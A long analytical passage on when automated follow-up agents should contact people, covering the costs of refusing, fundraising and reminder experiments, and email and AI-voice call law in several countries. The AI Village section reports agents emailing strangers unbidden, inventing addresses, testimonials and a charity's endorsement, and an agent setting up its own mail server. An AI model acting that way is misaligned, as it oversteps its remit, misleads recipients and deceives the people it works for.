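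Costs this large would lower the number of messages the stopping rule allows. In the earlier $200 example, counting the recipient's time gave a limit of six messages. If each message also cost the recipient $1.44 to refuse, the limit would be two, and at $3.75 it would be one. An email is surely easier to refuse than a person on the doorstep, so these figures are too high for most messages, but even a small fraction of them would exceed the ten cents' worth of time.

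### Using another door

Shoppers make an effort to avoid being asked for something. For *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston for four days in December 2009. Some only rang the bell and avoided eye contact, while others tried to catch each person's eye, greeted them and said "Please give today".

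When only one door had a bell ringer, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount of money by 69%. Almost nobody avoided silent ringers, but asking aloud reduced the number of people using that door by nearly a third, from 2,563 to 1,728 over equal periods.

Most of the missing shoppers apparently used a third door, by the recycling area. Nobody was counting there, so the researchers had to infer this from lower traffic at the other two doors, with only 16 blocks of about 90 minutes to compare. They later counted shoppers for four days without any bell ringers and found steady traffic across the same time slots, so the drop is unlikely to be due to an unlucky choice of hours.

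*Fair weather avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar experiment at a superstore in Anchorage, Alaska, based on an earlier draft of that study. A fundraiser's presence reduced a door's share of arriving shoppers by 8.9% on three days of normal weather, but made no noticeable difference on a fourth day, when it was −18°C. The effect was much smaller than in Boston, perhaps because the Boston store had a convenient extra door and the researchers there also counted people leaving. All three Boston researchers also worked on the Anchorage experiment, so it is not a fully independent check. One cold day is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that people avoid a request when it is easy to avoid.

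Andreoni and colleagues believe that a direct request stirs empathy, so people who expect to give in keep away. DellaVigna and colleagues treat refusing as unpleasant, so people try to avoid having to do it. Both explanations fit the shoppers' behaviour, and in both the direct request raises the money and also drives people away. A newsletter resembles a bell ringer who says nothing, while a personal email that asks a question is closer to one who says "Please give today". Follow-up agents make it easy to send personal emails like this to everyone who used to receive a newsletter.

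### From phones, clinics and doorsteps to strangers

The finding that alerts briefly distract people probably applies best to automated follow-ups. Even blurred notifications slowed people down in the experiments, so an alert can interrupt recipients before they know who sent it. After that, a stranger's message should lose their attention faster than a friend's, unless the agent has made it look personal. Email that arrives without a sound or pop-up may not cause this distraction, but the experiments did not test it.

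Clinicians get reminders at work, about their own patients, from software that often has a good reason to interrupt. Strangers have no obligation to read an agent's emails, so they may stop sooner. This decline would be hard to detect from reply rates to cold emails, which are already close to zero. Ancker and colleagues had the same difficulty with drug warnings, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. Growing fatigue would show up more clearly in how many other messages recipients miss, but the sender never sees those misses.

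The pressure a prompt exerts depends heavily on the channel. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier expected their findings to apply to fundraising by phone, but less so by mail. By that reasoning, an agent that phones people can exert much more pressure than one that emails them. Email recipients can also easily set up a filter or click an unsubscribe link, which some donors use after a fundraising reminder. But a filter won't help much if the agent writes on behalf of a manager, a landlord or a friend, because the recipient has to refuse someone they know.

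Every donor in these experiments dealt with a human fundraiser. People may find it easier to refuse software because they cannot hurt its feelings, and debtors' reactions to AI callers could provide evidence of this. But if recipients think a person wrote the message, there is no reason to expect them to feel less pressure.

The largest gap is that neither the doorstep experiment nor the supermarket experiments measured what happens when someone refuses and the same person asks again. A fifth refusal might be easier than the first because the recipient is annoyed and no longer feels any need to be polite, or harder because guilt has built up. Setting the stopping rule requires knowing whether each new message burdens the recipient more than the last.

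An experiment could measure the pressure and fatigue that follow-ups cause by randomly assigning people to receive one, three or six of them, from either an agent or a named person. Half the people would have an easy way to opt out, and everyone would also receive one message from another sender that they would want to read. How much less often people agreed when they could easily opt out would indicate how much agreement came from pressure. The number who missed the other sender's message would indicate how much fatigue the follow-ups had caused.

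## Deciding whether to make the first contact

A principal can spare someone all of these burdens by never contacting them. The stopping rule doesn't help much with this decision, because the first message has the best chance of success and so almost always passes. But the first message also starts the sequence, and it is the only one that a stranger has had no chance to refuse.

It helps to decide in a fixed order. The principal first needs a reason for the contact that this recipient would recognise, and then the recipient's permission if the law requires it. Whether the law requires it depends partly on the channel. A message that is lawful to email without consent may be unlawful if an AI voice reads it out over the phone. The last step is to check whether the agent must reveal that it is an AI.

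### A reason the recipient would recognise

One way to check for a reason to make contact is to finish the sentence "I am writing to you because" with a fact the recipient would accept. "You haven't paid for your sign" and "you asked us for a quote in May" both pass, though the first is unwelcome. "You run a café and we make signs" is weaker because it applies to every café in the country, and "I need twenty sales this month" is only a fact about the principal.

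Checking for a reason to contact someone matters more for agents than for people. A person usually has a reason before choosing whom to contact, but a follow-up agent often starts with a goal and a list, and a language model can write a plausible reason for contacting anyone on the list. The principal can guard against this by recording a reason for each person before the agent drafts anything, and by having the agent skip anyone with no recorded reason.

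### Permission to send an email

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business send commercial email to a stranger without asking first, as long as the email is honest about its sender and subject, makes clear that it is an advertisement, gives a postal address and offers a working way to opt out. The recipient has to opt out of each sender's emails separately. If 200 companies each lawfully write once, the recipient gets 200 emails and 200 unsubscribe links.

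Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom use opt-in models, which require consent before the first message. Canada's anti-spam law covers commercial emails and texts. A message asking for consent counts as commercial, so a sender cannot get around the law by writing to ask. But consent can be implied, generally for two years after a purchase and six months after an enquiry. It is also implied if someone has published a business address without a note refusing unsolicited messages and the message is relevant to their work. Australia's Spam Act, which a single message can break, also allows senders to infer consent from an existing relationship or a published work address.

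The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers that lawyers call the "soft opt-in". A company that obtained an address while making a sale may advertise its own similar products, as long as the customer could refuse at the time and can refuse in every later message. Each member state sets its own rules for emails to companies, and Germany generally requires consent for those too. The UK has a similar soft opt-in and requires no consent for emails to companies, but it treats sole traders and some partnerships as individuals.

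These exceptions make opt-in law less strict for business prospecting than the term "opt-in" implies, because they cover the published work addresses that prospecting agents collect. But whether an exception applies depends on facts about each person, such as the date of their last purchase or a notice on their website. Checking those facts for 10,000 people was impractical for a bulk mailer in 2003. An agent that already reads each prospect's website to write a tailored email can also look for a notice refusing such emails.

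### Permission to call or text

American law is much stricter about artificial voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans calling cellphones with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has given "prior express consent". *Delivery restrictions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), exempts emergency calls, and the FCC can grant other exemptions.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act because no person is speaking the words. The ruling covers cloned voices and systems that hold a conversation, and it rejects any exception for technology sold as equivalent to a live agent. The FCC relied partly on an earlier ruling that call centres needed consent even when a worker chose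 which recordings to play. A principal therefore probably can't avoid the consent requirement by having someone supervise an AI caller.

The FCC requires written consent for calls that advertise something. Ordinary consent is enough for calls on behalf of tax-exempt nonprofits and for certain health care messages, according to the rule's text on FindLaw.

The basic rule still applied in late 2026, although some courts had weakened the requirement for written consent. In February, a federal appeals court held that consent to telemarketing calls with artificial or prerecorded voices may be oral or written, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026). The decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland also rejected the written-consent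 requirement. The FCC's latest changes took effect on 25 November. They concern opt-outs and fraud alerts from banks, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 and 2025 gave courts more freedom to reject an agency's interpretation of a statute, so in principle they could also reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices. But the ruling closely follows the word "artificial" in the Act, and a federal appeals court had described AI-generated voices the same way in 2023.

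Texts are less protected than voice calls. Manatt's *Chatbot Not a Voice for TCPA Purposes* describes a case in which a man who had received texts from a recruitment chatbot argued that its conversational style gave it a metaphorical "voice". A California federal court disagreed. Consent may still be necessary if the sender uses an autodialer, but the Supreme Court has limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts people on a chosen list usually won't qualify as an autodialer.

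Courts also disagree about whether texts count as calls. A federal appeals court held in January that they do, according to Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026). But Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* describes lower courts that have refused to let people sue over marketing texts to numbers on the national do-not-call list. An agent in the United States may therefore need consent to deliver a message by voice call but not to send the same message by text.

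### One email and one call in three countries

Suppose the sign-maker wants new customers and gives the agent the details of another café owner. She is a sole trader who has never dealt with the sign-maker. Her website lists an email address and a mobile number and has no notice that marketing is unwelcome. The agent plans to email her an offer and then ring her mobile using an AI voice.

| Country | Marketing email | AI-voice marketing call to her mobile |
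|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful without consent if it meets the CAN-SPAM conditions | Unlawful without consent, which the FCC says must be written |
| Canada | Probably lawful, because she published the address and a sign is relevant to her business | Unlawful without express consent, because the rules on automated calls cover synthesised voices |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful without consent, because she is a sole trader | Probably unlawful without consent |

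The countries' rules differ on the email but are largely the same for the call. Small changes to the facts can change whether consent is needed. If the café were a limited company, the British email would not need consent, even though the same woman would read it. If the American call went to the café's business landline, the federal consent rules for artificial voices would generally not apply, because they cover cellphones, homes and certain special lines.

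It is unclear whether British law permits the call. The regulation refers to automated systems that play "recorded matter", which may or may not include a voice that composes its replies during the call. If it doesn't, the call might be lawful unless the recipient has objected or joined the national register of people who refuse sales calls.

An agent that contacts people across borders has to work out which country each recipient is in before it writes, and an email address often doesn't show this. If the country is unknown, the principal can apply the strictest rule that might cover the recipient.

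### Saying that the sender is an AI

Even when a person has agreed to hear from a company, the company's agent may have to disclose that it is an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the message is selling anything.

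The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI to be disclosed. An artificial-voice call must begin by stating who is responsible for it, but the FCC's 2024 ruling does not require the call to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. The FCC (2024) proposed such a disclosure later that year and sought comment on technology that could alert people to AI-generated calls. Some states have narrower rules. California bans using bots online to deceive people about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires a business's AI to disclose that it is AI if a consumer clearly asks.

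If people find software easier to refuse than a person, disclosing that the sender is software helps the recipient, and the principal has a reason to avoid doing so. But the disclosure comes too late to prevent the interruption, so it cannot replace a good reason for the contact or the recipient's consent.

### Messages that sell nothing

Most of the email rules apply only to commercial messages. CAN-SPAM and the Canadian and Australian laws don't cover a thank-you note, a request for an interview or a reminder to a colleague. Australia also exempts many messages from charities and political parties from its consent rule. Britain's definition of marketing is broader and includes appeals for a charity or a cause, but not an ordinary request for a favour. European data protection law may limit how an agent collects addresses, though it doesn't directly give people a right to be left alone.

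The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for automated calls to cellphones from campaigners as well as sellers, because Congress found that people considered automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". Noncommercial calls to home landlines are exempt, up to a limited number.

On 31 August 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to extend this exemption to cellphones. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the change would let any caller use an AI voice for noncommercial political calls without the recipient's consent. Each caller could call a number up to three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

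Club for Growth argues that the current rules restrict political speech and that AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that an exemption from those rules could cover live conversations with a language model as well as recorded messages. Opponents point to a 2024 call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warns of more unwanted calls and more deepfakes in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*.

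The number of callers is a stronger argument against the petition than the New Hampshire call, since some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. If twenty political groups each called a voter three times in 30 days, the voter would receive sixty calls. Club for Growth also compares its calls with those about package deliveries, which the FCC already exempts. But someone waiting for a parcel has a reason to want the call, while a campaign calls mainly for its own reasons.

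### The AI Village emails

In 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, began emailing strangers although nobody had told them to use email. The agents were language models, each with a computer, internet access and a Google account. They shared a group chat and worked towards broad goals set by the organisers.

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Village's own account, Tekofsky says that four Claude models attempted to send about 300 emails in two weeks. One of the agents' goals was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to check whether people were eligible for benefits, and the agents emailed charities to promote it. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, so they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because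 the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Heifer International was the only charity that replied about the benefits tool, and two of its representatives separately turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the refusal and the supposed endorsement. The puzzle emails included invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

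Other models contacted far fewer people. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. With no rule about whom to contact, how many strangers an agent contacted depended largely on its model. One run is too little to show how these models usually behave, and newer models may act differently.

On Christmas Day 2025, AI agents in an experiment had the goal to "do random acts of kindness". One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, sent thank-you emails to three famous programmers: Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the events from the experiment's logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his software changes, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs about his work, including the Go programming language and the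 UTF-8 text standard. After sending the email, it checked that its sent-email count had risen from 58 to 59 and began looking for a fourth person to thank. Another agent, GPT-5.2, thanked a nonprofit that teaches research computing and added that no reply was needed.

Pike responded with a public post that attacked the AI industry's spending and environmental damage and said he couldn't "remember the last time I was this angry". AI Village's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time. He is surely right about the time, but Pike objected to being thanked by a machine at all, and a shorter email would not have changed that. This was one person's unusually strong reaction, although Binksmith said other people had also been more negative than the organisers expected.

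The email said it came from an AI, named the model, and warned that AI Village publishes conversations with its agents by default, which is another reason not to reply. Some readers blamed Anthropic, which had developed the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. The principal's name is more useful than the model's to someone who wants to complain or opt out.

Binksmith said that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and that they should probably have done so when the agents began writing to charities. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith also defended the research, saying it was valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may be true, but some of the observations came from strangers who had not agreed to take part.

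Tekofsky's account of the 300 emails is mainly about whether the agents were honest. Willison thinks this misses the point. He argues that agents will make mistakes, and that the fault lay in letting them email real people without human review. He believes only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

The invented addresses support Willison's argument. They kept most of the emails from reaching anyone, so an agent that got every address right would have disturbed several times as many people. The false claims caused separate harm because they misrepresented Heifer and could mislead charities, but correcting them would not have given the agents a better reason to write.

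Human review doesn't guarantee that spam will be stopped, since people have always sent plenty of it, and someone approving 300 drafts may stop reading them. But it makes sending more expensive. At $25 an hour, a 30-second check costs about 21 cents. In the earlier example with a $200 sale, that cost would cut the agent's sequence from nine messages to five, close to the six that were worthwhile once the recipient's time was counted. For first contacts, the main benefit may be that a person has to look at the recipient's name and ask why the agent is writing to them.

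### An agent with ten dollars to make

Willison first thought that the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that had apparently set up its own mail server.

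An agent calling itself Tenner told the security expert Schneier that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It had three rules: it could not use its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. None of the rules limited whom it could contact. It described twenty hours of failed attempts to open accounts on websites and payment services, and sent Schneier the results as security research. It said that six of its seven outgoing messages had been accepted.

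A money target gives an agent a reason to approach strangers, because the money has to come from someone. It is less clear how this email would have helped, since Tenner asked for nothing and said its work was free. It may have hoped that publicity would bring in money, or it may have drifted away from the target. The only evidence for the story is the email, which a person could have written. If the story is accurate, the rules stopped the agent from lying about what it was but let it write to anyone.

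Tenner complained that websites block agents that admit to being AI just as they block those that hide it, which rewards concealment. That is a fair criticism of sites that would accept some honest bots, but many sites want no bots at all, even honest ones. In a second email that Schneier published, another agent reported that eight of 257 discussion sites with application forms had added instructions meant to catch AI applicants, and so were refusing agents before any had applied.

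Schneier joked that the text used to train AI models must suggest that he is someone to write to about security problems. Training data could also explain why the AI Village agent chose Pike, Hejlsberg and van Rossum. If agents choose people partly by how often they appear in training data, unsolicited messages will concentrate on well-known people.

### What counts as spam

Spamhaus, whose blocklists help mail providers filter email, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk, whether or not it sells anything. "Unsolicited" means that the recipient has not given verifiable permission, and "bulk" means that the message belongs to a larger set with substantially the same content. A charity appeal can therefore be spam, while a single sales enquiry to a stranger is normal email. Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) accused spammers of redefining the word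 to exclude their own email.

This definition covers noncommercial messages but leaves a gap for agents. Spamhaus has seen cold emailers use language models to produce many versions of one basic message, and it still treats the results as spam. The definition still fits when only the wording differs, but it is harder to apply when an agent researches each person and writes something that would make no sense to anyone else.

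Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk, with substantially the same message going to many recipients. The Christmas emails fit this definition poorly, because the six paragraphs about Pike's career were not substantially the same as the note to van Rossum. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, a trade article, calls them textbook spam under Spamhaus's definition because they were unsolicited and automated, but automation is not one of its criteria. The emails promoting the benefits tool fit much better, because they made the same request to many charities.

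The more technical version of Spamhaus's test is whether the recipient's identity is irrelevant because the message would suit many other people equally well. For agents, it would help to apply this test to the reason for writing as well as to the text. The email to Pike was about him, but the agent was looking for people to thank, and any admired programmer would have suited that purpose. On that reading, he was one of many interchangeable recipients, as the charities were.

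M3AAWG, an industry group of mail providers and senders, concentrates on deception. It condemns unsolicited messages that imitate one-to-one outreach to win business or some other professional benefit, according to Spam Resource's *New M3AAWG publication* (2025). The thank-you notes mostly don't fit this description, since they sought no business and said that an AI had written them. emailexpert argues that the agent's check of its sent folder was "simulated engagement", a practice that M3AAWG opposes. This seems wrong, because simulating engagement means making it look as if recipients are opening or answering emails, and the agent was only checking that its own email had gone out.

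These definitions matter because mail providers can block email that the law allows. Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* require every subscriber to confirm their address by clicking a link, and warn against bought or harvested lists. Such lists often contain spam traps, addresses that exist to catch careless senders. An agent that guesses addresses might also email one. A sign-maker in the United States could therefore send a lawful campaign to cafés, end up on a blocklist, and no longer be able to get invoices through to existing customers.

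## Setting the number and spacing of follow-ups

If nobody answers the first message, the principal has to choose how many more to send, how far apart, through which channel and at what hours. Research on reminders offers reasonable guidance on the first two follow-ups and very little on later ones. Most of this research concerns patients and survey participants, so it applies better to an agent that writes to its principal's own customers than to one that writes to strangers.

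### What the first reminder gains

One reminder helps people keep medical appointments. *The Effectiveness of Mobile-Health Technologies to Improve Health Care Service Delivery Processes*, a review, combined eight trials that compared a text reminder with no reminder. Patients who received the text were 6% more likely to attend. If 80 out of 100 patients would have come anyway, about 85 come after a text, so the reminder prevents roughly a quarter of missed appointments. Results varied a good deal between trials, so a particular clinic could gain more or less.

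Reminders also bring in more survey responses. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* reports that 21% of people in a Danish national survey answered within 14 days of the invitation and another 10% answered after a reminder. The paper suggests a rule of thumb that a reminder increases the number of responses by about half.

*Effect of questionnaire length, personalisation and reminder type on response rate* describes a postal survey of about 1,000 people, in which 10% returned the questionnaire before a reminder and another 7% afterwards. The short questionnaire had a 20% response rate and the long one 14%, so shortening it raised the response rate by nearly as much as the reminder did. Personalising the request made little difference (18% against 16%, which could easily be chance). Follow-up agents are good at personalising requests, but asking for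 less may get more replies.

Neither survey had a comparison group that received no reminder. Some people would have answered late anyway, so the true gain is smaller than these figures.

### What later reminders gain

The useful figure for the stopping rule is the share of remaining non-responders who answer the next message. The earlier worked example assumed that this share halves each time. *Commencement of and Retention in Web-Based Interventions and Response to Prompts* provides a longer series from two trials of online health programmes, AdultCan and Heart. Participants received a request to fill in a questionnaire, then up to two reminders. The table compares these trials with the two surveys.

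| Group | Answered the first request | Answered the first reminder, of those still silent | Answered the second reminder, of those still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish national survey | 21% | 13% | – |
| Postal survey | 10% | 8% | – |
| AdultCan, at the start | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| AdultCan, second follow-up | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Heart, at the start | 57% | 51% | 69% (by phone) |
| Heart, second follow-up | 41% | 42% | 38% (by phone) |

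In the two surveys the share fell by between a quarter and two-fifths, while in the trials it hardly fell at all. This is probably because the trial participants had agreed to take part, so those who didn't reply had often forgotten or were busy. In a survey of the general public, more of those who don't reply have already decided not to answer.

Even when the response rate holds steady, each reminder brings fewer answers than the last because fewer people are left to respond. At the start of AdultCan, the first request brought 413 answers, the first reminder 299 and the second 162. A quarter of the participants never answered.

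Cancer patients show a similar pattern. The review *Interventions influencing patient-reported outcomes (PROs) response rates in cancer* describes one study that used repeated telephone reminders and reached a total response rate of 71%. About 27% of patients answered the first mailing, and two later rounds brought in another 22% and 20.5%.

There is much less evidence about the fourth reminder, let alone the eighth, but some organisations send that many. *Forgetful or Reluctant?* (Damgaard, Gravert and Villalobos) describes a large American charity whose members may receive up to eight rounds of reminders when their membership expires.

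### How far apart to send them

Researchers have studied the spacing of follow-ups less than their number. *The effects of a special sequential mixed-mode design, and reminders* cites a recommendation by Hoonakker and Carayon to send at least three survey reminders, three days apart, because most answers to web surveys arrive within three days. Donations arrived even faster in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, in which Damgaard and Gravert (2014) sent 62,000 emails and texts with deadlines of different lengths to past donors of a Danish charity. Gifts rose on the day of the email and then dropped to almost nothing, however long the campaign lasted.

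A sender who has waited three days has usually received most of the answers that the message will bring. That makes a short interval possible, but it doesn't show that a reminder works better on day 3 than on day 14. Testing that would require randomly assigning recipients to different intervals.

The nearest evidence comes from two trials in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a large review. They compared sending a text on the day a questionnaire was posted with sending one a few days later. Sending the text later had no clear effect, but the trials had only 771 participants, so it could have substantially reduced the odds of a response or more than doubled them.

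### Sixteen gifts and 132 unsubscriptions

Most studies of reminders count only responses, but Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, also counted unsubscribes. Working with DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, they emailed 17,391 previous donors to ask for money for poor children in Africa. The email promised that an anonymous donor would add 10 kroner for each person who gave within ten days. A week later, they sent a reminder with no new information to a randomly chosen half, except those who had already given or unsubscribed.

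| | Email only | Email and reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People emailed | 8,692 | 8,699 | |
| Gave money | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) | 16 |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.1%) | 318 (3.7%) | 132 |

The charity lost about eight subscribers for each extra gift the reminder brought in. The rise in unsubscriptions is far too large to be chance, but the rise in gifts is less certain. If the reminder had no effect, a difference in gifts that big would still appear about 7% of the time. *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, Gravert's own account in Behavioral Scientist, gives increases of 66% in gifts and 76% in unsubscriptions, but the counts in the table imply 53% and 71%.

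By these counts, about 2.1% of recipients unsubscribed after the first email and 1.6% of the remainder after the reminder. These rates seem to contradict Damgaard. *Reminder emails increase the number of donations, but…* (Jensby, 2017) reports him as saying that far more people unsubscribe in response to the reminder than to the first email. The lower rate doesn't prove that the reminder was any less annoying, because the most easily annoyed people had probably left already. But gifts fell faster than departures, so the reminder lost about eight subscribers per gift, compared with about six for the first email.

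The second experiment, in 2015, tested whether people leave because they expect more emails. About 43,500 past donors received the same appeal, with only the closing lines changed. One group learned that the charity normally wrote once a month. A second group learned this too, but also that the charity would write only once in the next three months. A third learned that the next email would bring a special offer, a free meal for a child for each person who gave.

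In the group that expected monthly emails, 71 people unsubscribed. The promise of fewer emails cut this to 44, and the special offer cut it to 52, though the second drop could be due to chance. Donations did not change. In the journal version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) treat this experiment as evidence that people anticipate the annoyance of future emails.

But the benefit of the promise didn't last. When the charity sent its next email a month later, 70 people unsubscribed from the monthly group, 90 from the group promised fewer emails and 97 from the group promised an offer. Over the two emails, the totals were 141, 134 and 149. The promise seems to have delayed unsubscribing more than it prevented it, so a principal shouldn't expect such a promise to make up for a message that people don't want.

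### Putting a price on annoyance

Damgaard and Gravert estimated the cost of an email to its recipient from what people gave up by unsubscribing. In their model, a donor's wish to give rises and falls from month to month. Someone who receives an email always bears an annoyance cost, Λ, and gives only if the wish is strong enough that month. Someone who unsubscribes avoids all future annoyance, but forgets to give in months when giving would have been a pleasure. The donor therefore unsubscribes when

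expected future annoyance > expected pleasure from gifts that the donor would otherwise forget.

Damgaard and Gravert used 54 months of gifts from about 12,500 people to estimate the right-hand side. In their formula, a gift of g kroner gives a net pleasure of a × log(1 + g) − g, where a measures how much the person wants to give that month. The best gift is then a − 1 kroner if a is greater than 1, and nothing otherwise. They inferred from the gift history how often a was greater than 1. They then looked for the value of Λ at which the model predicts the observed unsubscribe rate of 0.5%.

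The estimated burden on the recipient was 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per email, assuming donors look a year ahead. That equals about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. An email that leads to a gift leaves the donor about 723 kroner better off on average, but only 1.5% of recipients give in a month. The average recipient loses 1.69 kroner per email, while the charity gains about 1 krone after allowing for lost subscribers.

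This price could be much too high or much too low. The model assumes donors differ only in their passing mood. But when the charity asked people why they were leaving, the most common answer was that they no longer wanted to give to it. These people lose nothing by unsubscribing, so a very slight annoyance might be enough to make them do it, in which case Λ is too high. The model also assumes that unsubscribing takes no effort. By its own estimates, the average donor would be better off leaving, but only one in 200 did. If the others were annoyed but didn't make the effort to find the link, Λ is too low.

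The charity's own gain is uncertain too. Damgaard and Gravert estimated that each person who unsubscribed gave 0.62 kroner a month less than they otherwise would have, though the difference could be due to chance. At a 10% annual discount rate, that loss is worth about 78 kroner per person.

Applying the same figure to the first experiment suggests that the reminder lost money. It raised an extra 0.42 kroner per person, which may also be due to chance, while the additional unsubscriptions cost about 1.18 kroner per person in future gifts. Gravert's article gives a more favorable estimate, in which lost future gifts cut the total gain by a third. In another version of the paper, Gravert and Damgaard (2016) concluded that the charity could end up worse off, depending on how heavily it discounts the future.

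### Why an agent that counts replies misses this

Suppose DanChurchAid had asked an agent to find the email sequence that brings in the most gifts. The agent would send one email to half the list and an email plus a reminder to the other half. After getting 30 gifts from the first half and 46 from the second, it would adopt the reminder for everyone. It might then test a second reminder, which would probably bring in a few more gifts and pass the same test.

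The loss would be very hard to see in later results. Damgaard and Gravert estimate that losing 132 subscribers reduces gifts by about 82 kroner a month. A group this size was giving roughly 45,000 kroner a month after the experiment, so the drop is less than 0.2%. It would continue for years, but the agent would have no reason to connect it with one reminder.

The response rate may even improve as people unsubscribe. Before the experiment, 1.6% of those who later unsubscribed gave in a given month, compared with 2.4% of those who stayed. As they leave, the average likelihood of giving among the people still on the list rises, so an agent that measures its performance by gifts per email will appear to be doing better.

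A principal can correct part of this by charging the agent for each unsubscription, at 78 kroner in this case, but that covers only the charity's loss. About 8,500 people received the reminder, and at 12.95 kroner each, their annoyance came to about 110,000 kroner. The reminder raised about 3,700 kroner, and the pleasure of the 16 extra donors adds only about 12,000 more. Even if the true annoyance were a fifth of the estimate, the reminder would have done more harm than good unless the charity used the money exceptionally well. Nearly all of the annoyance fell on people who neither gave nor unsubscribed, so it doesn't appear in the agent's data. The principal therefore has to add a charge for every message, whatever the recipient does.

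### Legal limits on sales calls

Some laws set the number directly, at least for phone calls. These limits apply on top of any consent that an AI voice requires.

| Place | Limit on repeated calls | Permitted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Three sales calls in 24 hours on the same subject | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., recipient's time |
| France | Four calls or attempts in any 30 days, and only with consent or under an exception | Monday to Friday, 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. to 8 p.m., except public holidays |
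| United States (federal) | No fixed number, but a ban on repeated ringing meant to annoy, and a 3% limit on abandoned calls | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m., recipient's time |
| United Kingdom | No fixed number, but penalties for "persistent misuse" of a phone network | No fixed hours for live sales calls |

A caller who made every call Florida allows could ring the same person 90 times in 30 days, compared with four times in France. Florida's limit also applies only to calls on the same subject, according to the 2025 statute text published by the Florida Senate. This is a weakness when the caller is an automated agent, because a language model can easily find a new subject for the fourth call. Switching phone numbers doesn't get around the limit, since the law counts calls from any number.

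France counts every call and attempted call by a business toward its limit, across all the business's numbers, including calls that another company makes on its behalf. Musset (2026) reports in *Démarchage téléphonique* that the consumer protection authority confirmed this limit in September 2026. The month before, France had replaced its do-not-call list with a requirement for prior consent.

Under the new French rules, consent lasts at most a year and cannot renew automatically, according to Service-Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026). The business must be able to prove consent, and any contract resulting from an unlawful call is invalid. A company may still call its customers about an existing contract, and sellers of newspaper and magazine subscriptions are exempt. The earlier frequency rule, as described on French Business Law, also required callers to wait 60 days after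 a refusal before calling again.

Under the old system, France fined an Ireland-based company €6 million in 2025 for calling people on the do-not-call list, according to PBS's *Violators face hefty fines under new french law banning unsolicited telemarketing calls*.

American federal law and British law concentrate on how callers behave. Call centres abandon calls when their software dials more numbers than staff can handle, so some recipients answer and find nobody there. Under the US Telemarketing Sales Rule, a call counts as abandoned if no sales representative comes on the line within two seconds of the recipient's greeting. A company avoids penalties if, among other conditions, it abandons no more than 3% of a campaign's answered calls, measured over 30 days.

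In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £2 million for persistent misuse, which covers repeated conduct that causes unnecessary annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety, including silent and abandoned calls. Persistent misuse depends on a pattern of conduct, so a caller cannot look up a safe number of calls per person.

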